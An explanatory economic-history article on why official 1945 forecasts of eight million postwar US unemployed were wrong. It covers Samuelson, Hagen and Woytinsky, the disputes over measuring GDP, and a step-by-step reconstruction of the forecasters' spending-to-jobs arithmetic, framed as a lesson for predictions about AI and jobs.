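# What the failed forecasts of a postwar depression teach about predicting AI's effect on jobs

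## What happened to American workers when the Second World War ended?

Reconversion was the American name for the shift of factories, workers and government controls from war production to civilian production after the Second World War. It mostly happened between the summer of 1945 and 1947. Before it began, some prominent economists and federal agencies warned that peace would bring back the mass unemployment of the 1930s. One official forecast had 8.1 million people out of work in early 1946, which was more than 5.5 million too high, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization. People now give similar warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), and the forecasts of 1945 give us a rare chance to check such warnings against a known outcome.

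### The size of the shock

During the war, federal purchases came to almost half of U.S. gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Within a year of the war's end, those purchases had fallen by 70 percent, according to *Why Didn't the U.S. Unemployment Rate Rise at the End of WWII?* (Fujita, Ramey and Roded, 2024), which follows thousands of workers through the 1940s. The forecasters of 1945 used gross national product (GNP), which counts the output of a country's residents and their capital, wherever they are. U.S. GNP and GDP were nearly equal at the time.

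In the first month of peace, 2.5 million workers lost their war jobs. Chiffrephilia's *1946 & all that* (2010), a blog post on the statistics of the period, puts the contracts that the War Department cancelled in August 1945 alone at nearly $23 billion, about a tenth of that year's GDP. Manufacturing did not return to its wartime peak until 1950.

At the same time, the armed forces were sending people home. This demobilization had begun before V-J Day, the day in mid-August 1945 when news came of Japan's surrender, and by then the country already had 2.5 million veterans. It had 8.6 million by January 1946 and 13 million a year after that. The usual figure of 13 million people leaving the armed forces is therefore right for the whole demobilization, but about 10.5 million of them left after V-J Day, including roughly six million in the first five months.

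People had reason to worry about jobs in 1945. Cancelling a bomber order would take away the wages of the workers building the bomber and reduce the country's disposable income, which is the money households have to spend or save after taxes, including government payments. Those households would then buy less from everyone else, while millions of ex-soldiers would need work.

### What happened to unemployment

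Unemployment hardly rose when the war ended. Fujita and colleagues put the rate at a low of 1 percent in the first half of 1945 and a peak of 4.2 percent in spring 1946. It then stayed just below 4 percent for several years, until the recession of 1949 pushed it to almost 8 percent. Okun's law, a rule of thumb in economics, holds that unemployment rises by about one percentage point for every 2 percent of output lost. Fujita and colleagues find that real GDP fell 24 percent after the war, relative to what the economy could normally produce. Okun's law would predict a 12-point rise in unemployment from a fall that size, but the actual rise was about three points.

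Some groups had a harder time than the average. About 14 percent of veterans who had started looking for civilian work were unemployed in the first months of 1946, though that fell to 6 or 7 percent by the end of the year. The unemployment rate reached 5 percent for men but was between 3 and 4 percent for women, even though the war plants had laid off many women.

Part of the explanation is whom the unemployment rate counts. Statistics count people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one. The labor force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, and the unemployment rate is the share of the labor force (usually the civilian labor force, which excludes soldiers) that is unemployed. An unemployed person who stops looking is no longer counted among the unemployed or in the labor force. For example, if 3 million people in a labor force of 60 million are unemployed,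 the rate is 5 percent. If 1 million of them stop looking, 2 million remain unemployed in a labor force of 59 million, and the rate falls to 3.4 percent although nobody has found work.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether someone was unemployed or out of the labor force. For part of their study, Fujita and colleagues used job histories that interviewers had collected in 1951, and they had to sort each spell without work by what the respondent remembered doing. They counted "looking for work" as unemployment, and "student", "housewife" and "taking it easy" as being out of the labor force.

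The rule matters a good deal for 1946, because the total labor force, including soldiers, shrank by about 10 percent between early 1945 and early 1946. A peak of 4.2 percent is good evidence that few people were searching for jobs and failing to find them, but much weaker evidence that everyone who left a war job took another job. The rate also doesn't measure the quality of the new jobs, and many civilians laid off at the end of the war moved into lower-level occupations.

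The rise in unemployment from 1 percent to 4 percent began at a level that peacetime would not have produced. In 1940, before the military buildup, the rate was 14.6 percent if people in the government's emergency work programs count as unemployed, and 9.5 percent if they don't. Forecasters who feared a return to the 1930s had those rates in mind. The economic historian Robert Higgs (1992) points out in *Wartime Prosperity?* that no economic theory is needed to explain why unemployment then fell. Between 1940 and 1944 the number of unemployed fell by 7.45 million on the official count, or 4.62 million on the narrower one, while the armed forces grew by 10.87 million. Of the 16 million people who served at some point in the war, 10 million were conscripts. A draft on that scale will nearly eliminate unemployment whatever else the government does.

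### Was there a depression in 1946?

Unemployment was around 4 percent after the war, although the official output figures alone might suggest that the pessimists were right. Coolidge Review's *The Mystery of the Missing Depression* puts the official fall in real GDP from 1945 to 1946 at 20.6 percent, worse than any single year of the Great Depression. The economist David Henderson, writing on Econlib (2010), cites an official fall of 12 percent in real GNP, and remarks that even this would fit anyone's idea of a depression. The output and unemployment figures conflict mostly because of problems with the output figures.

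"Real" output is output with price changes taken out. A statistician has to give tanks and cars prices to add them up, so when a country switches from making tanks to making cars, the same production can show up as a rise or a fall in output, depending on the prices used. Suppose an economy makes 100 tanks and 100 cars in one year, then 10 tanks and 160 cars in the next. If a tank and a car have the same price, output falls from 200 to 170, or 15 percent. If the statistician uses prices from a later decade, when a tank costs three times as much as a car, output falls by more than half, from 400 to 190. If the statistician leaves tanks out, output rises by 60 percent.

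The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts, used to value every year's output at the prices of a single recent year. The last such series used 1987 prices, which for weapons were far above those of the 1940s, and it showed output falling 25 percent from 1944 to 1947. In 1996 the bureau changed to a chain index, which measures each year's change using the prices of that year and the year before, then links the changes together. The chain index put the same fall at 13 percent. In *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth* (1997), Landefeld and Parker attributed the difference to the old series' use of 1987 prices for defense equipment instead of the low postwar prices.

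So the figure of "more than a fifth" has been superseded, though it is still cited. In the current official series, FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*, output fell 11.6 percent from 1945 to 1946 and 13.5 percent from 1944 to 1947. That is still a large fall, about half the size of the one between 1929 and 1933. But output had been so high that even at its low point in 1947 it was two-thirds above its 1939 level.

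Higgs thinks that correcting weapons prices does not go nearly far enough, partly because he considers wartime prices meaningless. From 1942 the government rationed goods, set prices, banned the production of many consumer goods and directed materials to arms factories, so the price of a tank was whatever officials had agreed to pay. GDP uses prices as weights because they are supposed to reflect what buyers think things are worth, and nobody was choosing between tanks and refrigerators on that basis. Higgs also argues that defense does not belong in the total, because it is an intermediate good, a cost of keeping a society safe enough to enjoy its real output. National accounts leave out intermediate goods, such as the flour that a baker buys, because their value is already in the bread. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounting, cut the value of overpriced munitions and left out soldiers'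 pay, but he held that victory in a war for survival is itself worth counting.

Higgs compared rival output series, some of which show a rise and others a fall. The table adds the current official figure.

| Measure of real output | Change, 1945 to 1946 |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department (BEA's parent), as published in 1990 | −19% |
| Commerce Department, as published in 1975 | −12% |
| Current official GDP (FRED) | −12% |
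| John Kendrick's estimate | −9% |
| Kuznets, with war output marked down | +8% |
| Kuznets, counting only consumption and additions to capital | +17% |
| Higgs, with all military spending removed | +27% |

The last row probably overshoots, as Higgs concedes, since some wartime plants and equipment went on to make civilian goods.

Practically all of the official fall in real output in 1946 comes from the statisticians' estimate that prices rose by about 12 percent. Before adjusting for inflation, GDP was almost flat, at $223 billion in 1945 and $222.1 billion in 1946, as Chiffrephilia notes. Price controls had held recorded prices down during the war, while shortages, shoddier goods and black markets raised what people really paid. When the controls ended, some of that hidden inflation entered the statistics all at once. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz built a price index to correct for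 this, and in Higgs's table it rises by less than 1 percent between 1945 and 1946. Using that index, real output in 1946 would be about level with 1945.

The Washington think tank CEPR (2010) treated the postwar slump as real rather than as an accounting illusion. It judged the downturn far more severe than the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, with GDP falling 10.9 percent in 1946 against 3.8 percent in the later recession. It also reported that the total of nonfarm payroll jobs and military posts fell by 6.7 million from 1945 to 1946, a figure that doesn't depend on how tanks and other military goods were priced. That count leaves out farmers and the self-employed, so some of the 6.7 million had probably gone back to a farm or opened a shop. Even so, far fewer Americans were working for pay in 1946 than a year earlier.

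This dispute matters less for jobs than it might seem. Higgs argues persuasively that civilians did not live well during the war and that living standards were not depressed in 1946. But a shipyard welder had a job and a wage whether or not landing craft belong in GDP, and lost both when the order ended. Higgs's own employment table shows the change in employment better than any output series. Soldiers, civilian employees of the military and workers in defense industries made up 39.2 percent of the total labor force in fiscal year 1945, which ended that June, and 8.9 percent a year later. Over the same year, the share in all other work rose from 59.5 to 88.5 percent, and the share unemployed rose from 1.3 to 2.6 percent.

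Real consumer spending also rose between 1945 and 1946, by 10 to 12 percent in the standard series and by 18 percent per person in Higgs's corrected figures. Whichever account of GDP one prefers, nearly a third of the labor force stopped working for the war within about a year, fewer people were at work afterward, consumers bought more, and only about one worker in 25 was unemployed.

### Why the episode comes up now

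People often answer worries about AI by citing failed predictions of mass unemployment. The commentator Roger Partridge (2026) recalls Jeremy Rifkin's 1995 forecast that automation would leave most of the world's workforce without work within a generation, and finds the warnings about AI no more convincing. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, made a similar point, noting that economists predicted in 1969 that computers would do away with managers and that the bank now has roughly 20,000 of them. The postwar forecasts also fit this argument, and in one respect they are the best example available. Rifkin's forecast covered about thirty years, long enough for many other things to affect the outcome. The forecasters of 1945 gave a number and a date, and the shock they feared came in full and on time, but the unemployment they predicted did not follow.

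Still, the failure of the postwar forecasts counts against forecasts about AI only to the extent that the two cases are alike. In 1945 people lost their jobs because one enormous customer, the government, stopped buying war goods. Their skills were still useful, and households wanted cars and houses that only human labor could supply. The fear about AI is that customers will keep buying but firms will no longer need the workers. That difference could make the comparison useless, or it could matter less than it first appears. To judge, we need to know what the forecasters of 1945 assumed and where they went wrong.

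## Who predicted mass unemployment, and how sure were they?

The most quoted warning about the postwar economy comes from Paul Samuelson, then a young economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later a Nobel laureate. In a chapter of *Postwar Economic Problems* (1943), edited by the Harvard economist Seymour Harris, Samuelson wrote of "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation which any economy has ever faced". Those words are the second half of an if-then sentence, though quoted alone they look like a badly wrong forecast of 1946.

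### Samuelson's two warnings

Samuelson's sentence was a conditional forecast. It described what would happen if the war ended suddenly within the next six months and the government then wound down the war effort hastily and without a plan, discharging the soldiers, ending price controls and shrinking the federal deficit from its wartime size to that of the 1930s. Two paragraphs later Samuelson added that it was "not intended as a picture of what will in fact happen". He expected the government to keep some controls for a while, taper off war production, and support discharged soldiers and the unemployed. He also allowed for a postwar boom, though he thought it would be an unhealthy one, driven by rising prices and speculation, that would end in collapse.

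The conditions only partly excuse him. The war lasted until August 1945, which gave people two more years to save money and go without new goods, and Samuelson had written that the backlog of postponed purchases would grow as the war went on. But demobilization was about as hasty as he had feared, and the government dropped or weakened several controls soon after V-J Day. He had also doubted that even the gentler course he expected would secure "full employment or any approach to it".

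Samuelson considered pent-up demand, the purchases that people and firms had wanted to make earlier but could not, but he thought it was too small to matter much. He pointed out that someone who has gone six years without a new car doesn't then buy six cars, and he estimated that American factories could fill the whole backlog in 18 months to two years. He also called pent-up demand "a fair-weather friend", because people who have put off a purchase can put it off again if they see unemployment rising.

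By 1944 Samuelson was writing with fewer conditions. In a two-part article in The New Republic, he attacked Washington's experts for their complacency "in the face of impending serious unemployment". The second part went through their reasons for hope, including the mild aftermath of the First World War, pent-up demand, accumulated household and business savings, and new technology such as television. He granted each of them "a grain of truth", but thought that even together they could not replace federal spending of $100 billion a year, half of it borrowed. He gave no unemployment figure, and the failure he described was milder than in 1943. Veterans would probably not be selling apples on street corners, he wrote, and the country would still have more real income than before the war.

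Samuelson did give one number that can be checked. He wrote that cuts in government spending should never outrun the expansion of the civilian economy by more than $10 billion in any six months. *Review of Economic Forecasts for the Transition Period* (Sapir, 1949), a post-mortem by a Budget Bureau economist who had helped make one of the government's forecasts, gives the actual figures. Between the third quarter of 1945 and the first quarter of 1946, the annual rate of government spending fell by $41 billion while private spending rose by $27 billion. The $14 billion gap was well over Samuelson's limit, but unemployment rose by only about 1.4 million.

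### The official eight million

The Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, the federal agency in charge of the return to a peacetime economy, published the famous forecast on August 15, 1945, in a report called *From War to Peace: A Challenge*. Hess (1968) quotes its main passages in the *John W. Snyder Oral History Interview, February 7, 1968*, an interview with the agency's former director. The agency's economists thought about half of the eight million workers in war plants could stay with their employers and make civilian goods. They expected about four million layoffs within two months and at least five million unemployed within three. By spring, they wrote, unemployment "may reach about 8,000,000".

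The same report described the coming unemployment as "considerable, but temporary". It ruled out a return to long periods of mass unemployment because pent-up demand at home and abroad would strain the country's capacity to produce. Hess told Snyder that these passages did not seem like the thoughts of one man. They are compatible, though, if they describe a bad winter followed by a strong recovery. The report was right about the strong demand but wrong that a slump had to come first.

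The best documented version of the forecast comes from the economist Everett Hagen, who presented projections that government economists had made in August and September 1945. In both of his projections, unemployment averaged 6.3 million in the last quarter of 1945 and 8.1 million in the first quarter of 1946. In the more favorable one, which Sapir reviewed, it then fell to 7.4 million by the second quarter of 1946, but in the other it reached 9.3 million by spring 1947, according to Woytinsky, Nienstaedt and colleagues (1947), *Comments on "Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period"*. On Hagen's figures, 8.1 million would have been about 15 percent of the civilian labor force, roughly the official rate for 1940.

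Sapir explains that economists from several agencies had worked out their method and basic assumptions together, in a committee centered on the reconversion office. Hagen's projections therefore do not independently confirm the official figure. The agencies' numbers differed a little, but an error in the shared method would have skewed them all in the same direction.

Other forecasts were much higher. Woytinsky (1946), in *Postwar Economic Perspectives*, summed up the pessimists' theory as implying 8 to 10 million unemployed in early 1946 and 12 to 15 million in 1947. The Cato Institute's account includes forecasts of 19 million from Leo Cherne of the Research Institute of America and 20 million from Boris Shishkin, an economist for the American Federation of Labor. Twenty million would have been more than a third of the civilian labor force. In a Mises Daily essay, the economist L. Albert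 Hahn recalls that the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal used the Swedish and Swiss press to spread the warning of many millions unemployed in an American study, Morris Livingston's "Markets After the War". Hahn had argued against such forecasts at the time because inflation, not deflation, had always followed wars.

### The forecasters who expected a boom

W. S. Woytinsky, an economist at the Social Security Board, had been predicting the opposite since the middle of the war. His memoir, *Stormy Passage*, reprints part of a wartime memorandum in which he expected inflationary pressure after the war and "very little unemployment". The board circulated the memorandum confidentially to other agencies but would not base its planning on it. In *We Discover America*, a later part of the memoir, he recalls that the head of an important war agency filed the memorandum with a note calling it "so absurd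 that it is not worth reading".

Woytinsky's first article in *Postwar Economic Perspectives*, from December 1945, is entirely about the years after the First World War. In the fourth, he explained why he thought expansion followed every major war. During a war people earn more than they can spend, because so much of what the country produces is weapons. They save the difference, and Woytinsky thought they save it to spend when cars and refrigerators are back in the shops, rather than for emergencies as in peacetime. When the war ends, workers in civilian industries are still earning, and everyone else can draw on savings, loans or relief. Together they try to buy more than the shops have. Firms that can sell whatever they make will hire, so the layoffs at the war plants don't set off further layoffs elsewhere.

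Samuelson drew the opposite lesson from the same precedent. In his 1943 chapter he argued that the economy had come through 1919 only because Washington could not stop spending. Federal war outlays were larger in the first months after the Armistice than at any time before it, and the country lent its allies another $2 billion. A burst of speculative stockbuilding followed, then collapsed. He thought pent-up demand had little to do with it. Samuelson and Woytinsky agreed that people had savings and had postponed purchases, but Samuelson thought unemployment would rise first and frighten people out of spending, while Woytinsky thought the spending would start before unemployment had time to rise.

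Woytinsky forecast unemployment by studying the labor market directly. He estimated that about 2.5 million Americans would be between jobs even at full employment, and expected the postwar market to be tighter than that. He then estimated how fast the army would release men, how many veterans would look for work, how many women, students and older people would stop working, and how quickly other industries would hire workers laid off by war plants. He predicted that unemployment would peak in March 1946 and be 2.3 million that August. The actual August figure was 2.1 million, and Sapir calls the predicted timing almost exactly right.

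Woytinsky published these figures in March 1946, when the first postwar winter was nearly over, though Sapir dates the basic estimates to the summer and early autumn of 1945. Their accuracy was also partly luck. In his memoir, Woytinsky claims credit only for ruling out a major depression and calls the exact hits largely accidental. The rest of his table supports this. He forecast that total consumer spending would fall from about $103 billion in 1945 to $90 billion in 1946, at 1944 prices, but it rose strongly. His forecast of total output for 1946 was lower than Hagen's. He predicted nearly full employment despite this only because he expected output per worker to fall much further than it did. The pessimists' worst error was to underestimate spending, and Woytinsky's spending figures were no better than theirs.

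Others expected a tight labor market. The Econometric Institute, a private firm that sold forecasts to businesses and investors, predicted on August 30, 1945, that only about 2.3 million people would be unemployed the following May, which is what the Census Bureau then found. But it overestimated both the armed forces and the total labor force by about two million, and it never explained its method. In September 1945 the economist Josef Steindl predicted in the bulletin of the Oxford Institute of Statistics that pent-up demand would drive a boom from spring 1946.

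Lawrence Klein, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on economic models, also made a forecast in the summer of 1945, predicting inflation, low unemployment and much higher output than the Washington projections did. He kept it to himself, and Sapir gave him credit for it afterward. Like the government forecasters, Klein used a mathematical model in the tradition of John Maynard Keynes. Anyone who calls the episode a defeat for Keynesian economics has to explain why one of the best forecasts came from a Keynesian model.

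The table sets the forecasts that named a figure for the first postwar year beside the actual numbers in Sapir.

| Forecaster | When made | Forecast of unemployment | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconversion office | August 15, 1945 | 5 million or more within three months | 1.9 million (last quarter of 1945) |
| Reconversion office | August 15, 1945 | perhaps 8 million by spring 1946 | 2.7 million (first quarter of 1946) |
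| Hagen, both projections | August–September 1945 | 6.3 million, last quarter of 1945 | 1.9 million |
| Hagen, both projections | August–September 1945 | 8.1 million, first quarter of 1946 | 2.7 million |
| Econometric Institute | August 30, 1945 | 2.3 million, May 1946 | 2.3 million |
| Woytinsky | summer to early autumn 1945 | 2.3 million, August 1946 | 2.1 million |

### How "may" became "will"

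In his own 1946 post-mortem, quoted by Econlib (2012), Klein recalled the headlines of the previous autumn: "Government economists predict 8 million unemployed by 1946." The headline left out the reconversion office's "may," the word "temporary" and its expectation of strong demand. It also attributed one agency's report to government economists in general, though Woytinsky was a government economist too.

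People also read Hagen's projections without their conditions. The projections assumed that price and wage controls would stay as they were, that taxes would fall by a certain amount and that the army would shrink on its official schedule. Hagen opened his paper by saying it was meant to illustrate a method, but Sapir reports that economists, the press and business all treated the numbers as straight forecasts. Sapir doesn't blame only the readers, because he thinks it was not quite legitimate to publish specific figures in the middle of a policy debate and then call them an illustration. He says the Washington projections were meant as something between a forecast and a recommendation.

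Some of these assumptions were also wrong in a way that makes the forecast error look worse. Hagen assumed that 8.2 million people would still be in the armed forces in early 1946, but the actual number was 5.2 million. Three million more people than expected had left the military, many of them needing work, yet unemployment was still 5.4 million below the forecast.

Snyder, who signed the official report, later disowned its best-known number, the forecast of eight million unemployed. He told Hess that he had taken over the agency on July 23, 1945, about three weeks before publication, and that the economist Robert Nathan and a group of young colleagues had done nearly all the statistical work under his predecessor, Fred Vinson. Snyder asked Vinson to sign the report, alone or jointly, but Vinson refused. Snyder gave way because President Truman wanted the report for a speech. Snyder said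 that he had never agreed with the forecast, because industry could switch to consumer goods faster than it assumed, and that he and two colleagues had opposed printing any figure.

Congress was then considering a full employment bill, which would have made the federal government responsible for seeing that there were enough jobs. Nathan had worked for the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, and Snyder recalled "considerable talk later" that the pressure for a big number was partly meant to impress Congress with the need for the bill. Snyder's account of the motive is secondhand, and he gave it 23 years later, after critics had blamed him for the figure. He also said the records of the agency's advisory committee would confirm his objections, a claim others could check.

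There is better evidence for a weaker version of the charge. Woytinsky, who had no mistaken report of his own to excuse, also thought that predicting a depression had become a way to argue for measures to prevent one, though he described the people who did this as well-intentioned. Samuelson openly wanted his 1944 article to worry the public and officials enough that they would act. None of this shows that anyone faked a number, and Hagen's result follows from his assumptions by ordinary arithmetic. But people who want a warning heard have little reason to stress that it is uncertain.

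### Were "the economists" confidently wrong?

Even at the time, people disagreed about what most economists believed. In 1944 Samuelson saw himself as a lone pessimist among complacent Washington experts, one of whom, he said, had predicted forty years of unbroken prosperity. Woytinsky remembered that nearly everyone in authority in wartime Washington expected a depression, and that he was the one eccentric who didn't. In his 1947 reply to Klein in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Woytinsky listed about thirty forecasts, about half of which predicted inflation. He had collected these himself rather than conducting a survey, and he had an interest in the result. Still, unless his list was very unrepresentative, it would be unfair to say that economists as a whole got it wrong. Sapir, who had been on the side that was wrong, agreed that every school had made both good and bad forecasts,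 though he thought that those who relied on models had done worst.

The word "confidently" is harder to dismiss, because the forecasters hedged in words but hardly at all in numbers. Hagen gave two projections, but both put unemployment in early 1946 at 8.1 million. Sapir calculated that an error of $10 billion either way in forecast output, which was quite possible, would have meant a difference of 5 or 6 million jobs between the two ends of the range. Around Hagen's figure, that gives a range of roughly 5 to 11 million, which still excludes the actual 2.7 million. In the comments on Hagen's paper, Woytinsky also allowed for errors in the labor force, working hours and output per worker, and thought that the forecast could be off by as much as 8 million either way.

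Sapir thought the error of four or five million in the unemployment forecasts mattered less than getting the direction wrong. He and his colleagues had warned of weak demand and falling prices, but the country got shortages and inflation. He wrote that it seemed "incredible that we could have missed the signs so badly". He noted that the projections could be called models resting on stated assumptions rather than forecasts, but he conceded that the record was not a very good one.

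Cafe Hayek (2012), an economics blog, is typical of how the episode is now retold. It quotes the end of Samuelson's 1943 sentence, including its conditions, but leaves out his statement that this was not a picture of what would happen and turns at once to why the Keynesians went so wrong. It does also quote Woytinsky, which most retellings don't. Readers in the autumn of 1945 had even less chance of seeing the opposing forecasts. Klein's was locked away, the board had circulated Woytinsky's memorandum confidentially, and the Econometric Institute sent its forecasts to paying subscribers, though its figures were printed that year in the record of the Senate hearings on the full employment bill.

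## How did the forecasters arrive at eight million?

The forecasters estimated what the government, businesses and households would spend, and from that, how much the country would produce. They then worked out how many jobs that output would require and counted the remaining workers as unemployed, which gave them the figure of eight million. Hagen called this the "nation's budget" method. Hagen and Kirkpatrick (1947) set out the equations in *Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period*, and readers can redo the calculation with some figures from Sapir.

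### From spending to output

GNP equals total spending, because someone buys everything a country produces, if unsold goods count as bought by the firm that holds them. But household spending depends on income, income depends on GNP, and GNP depends on household spending. The forecasters got around this circle by splitting spending into two parts. They took one part, called autonomous spending, as given instead of calculating it from income. They calculated the rest with a consumption function, an equation that predicts household spending from disposable income.

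The forecasters treated most of GNP as autonomous, meaning independent of income. They took their figures for government purchases from the official schedules for cutting war orders and releasing soldiers. Rent was nearly fixed, because rent controls were in force and the supply of housing could hardly grow in a few months. They also treated spending on cars and refrigerators as autonomous, because they thought that until mid-1947 buyers would mostly take whatever the factories could make.

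Investment was the shakiest item. Manufacturers had told the Department of Commerce that they planned to spend $4.5 billion on buildings and equipment in the year after victory in Europe. Before the war, manufacturers had made about a quarter of all such investment, so the forecasters multiplied by four to get $18 billion. They cut this to $15 or $16 billion for the first year in which materials would be freely available. For the last quarter of 1945, when materials would still be scarce, they allowed only $2.8 billion for construction and $6 billion for equipment. They added $4 billion for restocking because they thought firms' inventories were badly depleted. All the forecast's figures are in early-1945 prices and at annual rates, meaning what a full year would bring at that quarter's pace.

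That left nondurable goods, such as food and clothing, and services other than rent. Technicians at the Department of Commerce had compared household spending with disposable income from 1929 to 1940. On their equations, households spend 42.7 cents of each extra dollar on nondurable goods and 20 cents on these services. For 1945, in billions of dollars, the two equations add up to:

Spending = 8.5 + 0.627 × disposable income

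The forecasters then worked out how much disposable income households would have if GNP were $140 billion, $160 billion or $180 billion. In the $160 billion case for late 1945, they subtracted $33.4 billion for business taxes, excise and customs duties, and the reserves that firms set aside, mainly to replace worn-out equipment. They added $13.3 billion for government payments such as unemployment benefits and discharged soldiers' mustering-out pay. They then subtracted $6.1 billion for social insurance contributions and the profits that companies keep, and $16.2 billion for personal taxes, which left households with $117.6 billion.

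At a GNP of $140 billion they have $108.3 billion. So when GNP falls by $20 billion, households lose only $9.3 billion, because they and their employers pay less tax and more people draw unemployment benefits. A straight line through the three points gives:

Disposable income = 41.8 + 0.475 × GNP

Putting this into the spending equation gives spending on nondurable goods and services in terms of GNP alone:

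Spending = 34.7 + 0.298 × GNP

The forecasters made two adjustments to this, and treated both as autonomous. They added $2 billion of spending on nondurable goods to allow for pent-up demand and wartime savings. The consumption function has no term for savings, so households' wartime savings entered the calculation only through this $2 billion. They also subtracted $4.5 billion from spending on services. Shortages of staff and premises had held this spending about $6 billion below the level the equation gave for early 1945, and the forecasters expected the gap to close only gradually, by the end of 1946.

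For the last quarter of 1945, autonomous spending was therefore:

55.5 (government) + 12.8 (investment) + 9.0 (durable goods) + 6.0 (rent) + 2.0 (extra nondurable goods) − 4.5 (missing services) = 80.8

GNP is autonomous spending plus the spending that depends on GNP:

GNP = 80.8 + 34.7 + 0.298 × GNP

Subtracting 0.298 × GNP from both sides leaves 0.702 × GNP = 115.5, so GNP is $164.5 billion. The published forecast was $164.6 billion, and the difference is due to rounding.

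Dividing by 0.702 is the same as multiplying by 1.42, which is the model's multiplier, the predicted rise in GNP from one extra dollar of autonomous spending. If the government spends an extra dollar, GNP at first rises by a dollar and disposable income by 47.5 cents. Households spend 62.7 percent of that income, or 29.8 cents, on nondurable goods and services. This spending raises GNP again, which leads to another 8.9 cents of spending, then 2.6 cents, and so on. In total, GNP rises by $1.42.

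The multiplier also amplifies cuts in spending, which is why the forecasters were so worried. In the first half of 1945, GNP was running at $206.2 billion, of which the government bought $100.7 billion. The forecasters expected the government to cut its purchases by $45.2 billion by the end of the year, and the other autonomous items, including the two adjustments, to rise by about $16 billion, roughly half of it investment. That left a net loss of about $29 billion, which the multiplier turns into a fall of about $42 billion in GNP.

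GNP in the last quarter of 1945 was $185.2 billion, $20.6 billion above the forecast. About a third of the gap was due to rising prices, because the forecasters had assumed that prices would hold steady. The table shows where the gap arose, with actual spending at the prices people paid.

| Last quarter of 1945, $ billion a year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchases | 55.5 | 57.2 |
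| Investment, including net exports | 12.8 | 15.0 |
| Durable goods | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Rent | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Nondurable goods | 57.7 | 70.6 |
| Services other than rent | 23.5 | 27.3 |
| GNP | 164.6 | 185.2 |

The forecasters were fairly close on government purchases and investment, and almost exact on durable goods and rent. More than 80 percent of the gap was in nondurable goods and services, the spending they had calculated from income. Their multiplier explains only part of this error. With the actual GNP of $185.2 billion and their two adjustments, their equation gives $87.4 billion for nondurable goods and services, but households spent $97.9 billion. The forecast of consumer spending would therefore have been more than $10 billion too low even if the forecasters had known GNP in advance.

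### From output to jobs

To estimate jobs from output, the forecasters needed to know how much each worker would produce. They started with GNP in the first half of 1945 and subtracted soldiers' pay and interest on the government's debt, since civilian workers produce neither. Dividing the rest by the 51.6 million civilians then at work gave output per worker at the height of the war effort, which they expected to fall.

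The forecasters expected output per worker to fall for two reasons. First, people would work shorter hours. The forecasters assumed that the average week in private industry outside farming would fall from 44.6 hours to 40 by the end of 1946, a drop of 10 percent. Second, workers would produce less per hour. The forecasters allowed 2 percent for about a million people moving to farms and understaffed industries, where extra workers would add little to output, and another 4 percent for the disruption of reconversion and the loss of munitions work, in which an hour's labor counted for more output than average. If both changes applied to everyone, each worker would produce about 15 percent less by late 1946 (0.90 × 0.94 = 0.846), and the country would need more workers to make the same amount.

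This softened the blow considerably. For the last quarter of 1945, the forecasters expected GNP to be 20 percent lower than in the first half of the year but civilian employment to be only 11 percent lower, at 46.1 million. They put the labor force at 63.2 million, on their judgment of how quickly students, housewives and older people who had taken war jobs would stop working. Military schedules gave them 10.8 million people in the armed forces. Unemployment was whatever remained:

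63.2 − 10.8 − 46.1 = 6.3 million

For the first quarter of 1946 they repeated the calculation with new figures. Government purchases fell to $49 billion, investment and durable goods rose a little, and GNP came out at $161.8 billion, almost the same as the quarter before. The forecasters expected civilian employment to edge up to 46.5 million. But they also expected another 2.6 million people to leave the armed forces, while the labor force would shrink by only 400,000. So unemployment was:

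62.8 − 8.2 − 46.5 = 8.1 million

About six million of the predicted eight million unemployed came from the slump in output at the end of 1945. Most of the rest were veterans coming home to an economy that, in the forecast, had stopped shrinking but was adding hardly any jobs.

With a multiplier of 1.42 and Sapir's ratio of output to jobs, a $1 billion error in autonomous spending would change the unemployment forecast by about 400,000 people. The investment figure alone, which the forecasters had partly built by multiplying the results of a survey of manufacturers by four, could easily have been wrong by several billion.

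Hagen's two projections didn't show this uncertainty. They differed only after early 1946, mainly because the less favorable one assumed high unemployment would by then discourage business investment. Hagen had collected estimates from various economists before making his own, and Hagen and Kirkpatrick say few of those estimates fell outside the range of his two projections. That agreement may have made the range look more reliable than it was.

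Hagen and Kirkpatrick also give two reasons for not reading the 8.1 million as a plain forecast of unemployment. The calculation left out any emergency spending to create jobs, since one of its purposes was to show whether the government would need such spending. It was also meant to measure slack in the economy, not the number of unemployed people the Census Bureau would find. In a real slump, some people without jobs would sell things door to door, open small repair shops or go back to subsistence farming, and the Census would count them as employed. This is a fair point about a slump, but it doesn't explain the error, because in early 1946 employers were short of workers and output was well above the forecast.

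### Taking the error apart

Because the forecasters calculated unemployment by subtraction, we can split the error in their figure exactly into the errors in the numbers used in that subtraction. The table shows this split for the first quarter of 1946.

| Millions of people | Forecast | Actual | Effect on the unemployment forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor force | 62.8 | 59.2 | +3.6 |
| Civilian employment | 46.5 | 51.3 | +4.8 |
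| Armed forces | 8.2 | 5.2 | −3.0 |
| Unemployment | 8.1 | 2.7 | +5.4 |

The forecasters overestimated the labor force by 3.6 million people and underestimated civilian jobs by 4.8 million, and both errors raised their unemployment forecast. They also overestimated the armed forces by 3 million, which lowered it. Together, these errors made the forecast 5.4 million too high (3.6 + 4.8 − 3.0).

The errors in forecasting the labor force and the armed forces nearly cancel. The forecasters expected 54.6 million civilians to be working or looking for work, and the actual number was 54.0 million. One reason is that the army released men faster than scheduled, but Hagen and Kirkpatrick estimate that 1.5 to 2 million veterans rested before looking for a job, which kept them out of the civilian labor force. If they had all started looking at once, actual unemployment would have been much closer to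 the forecast.

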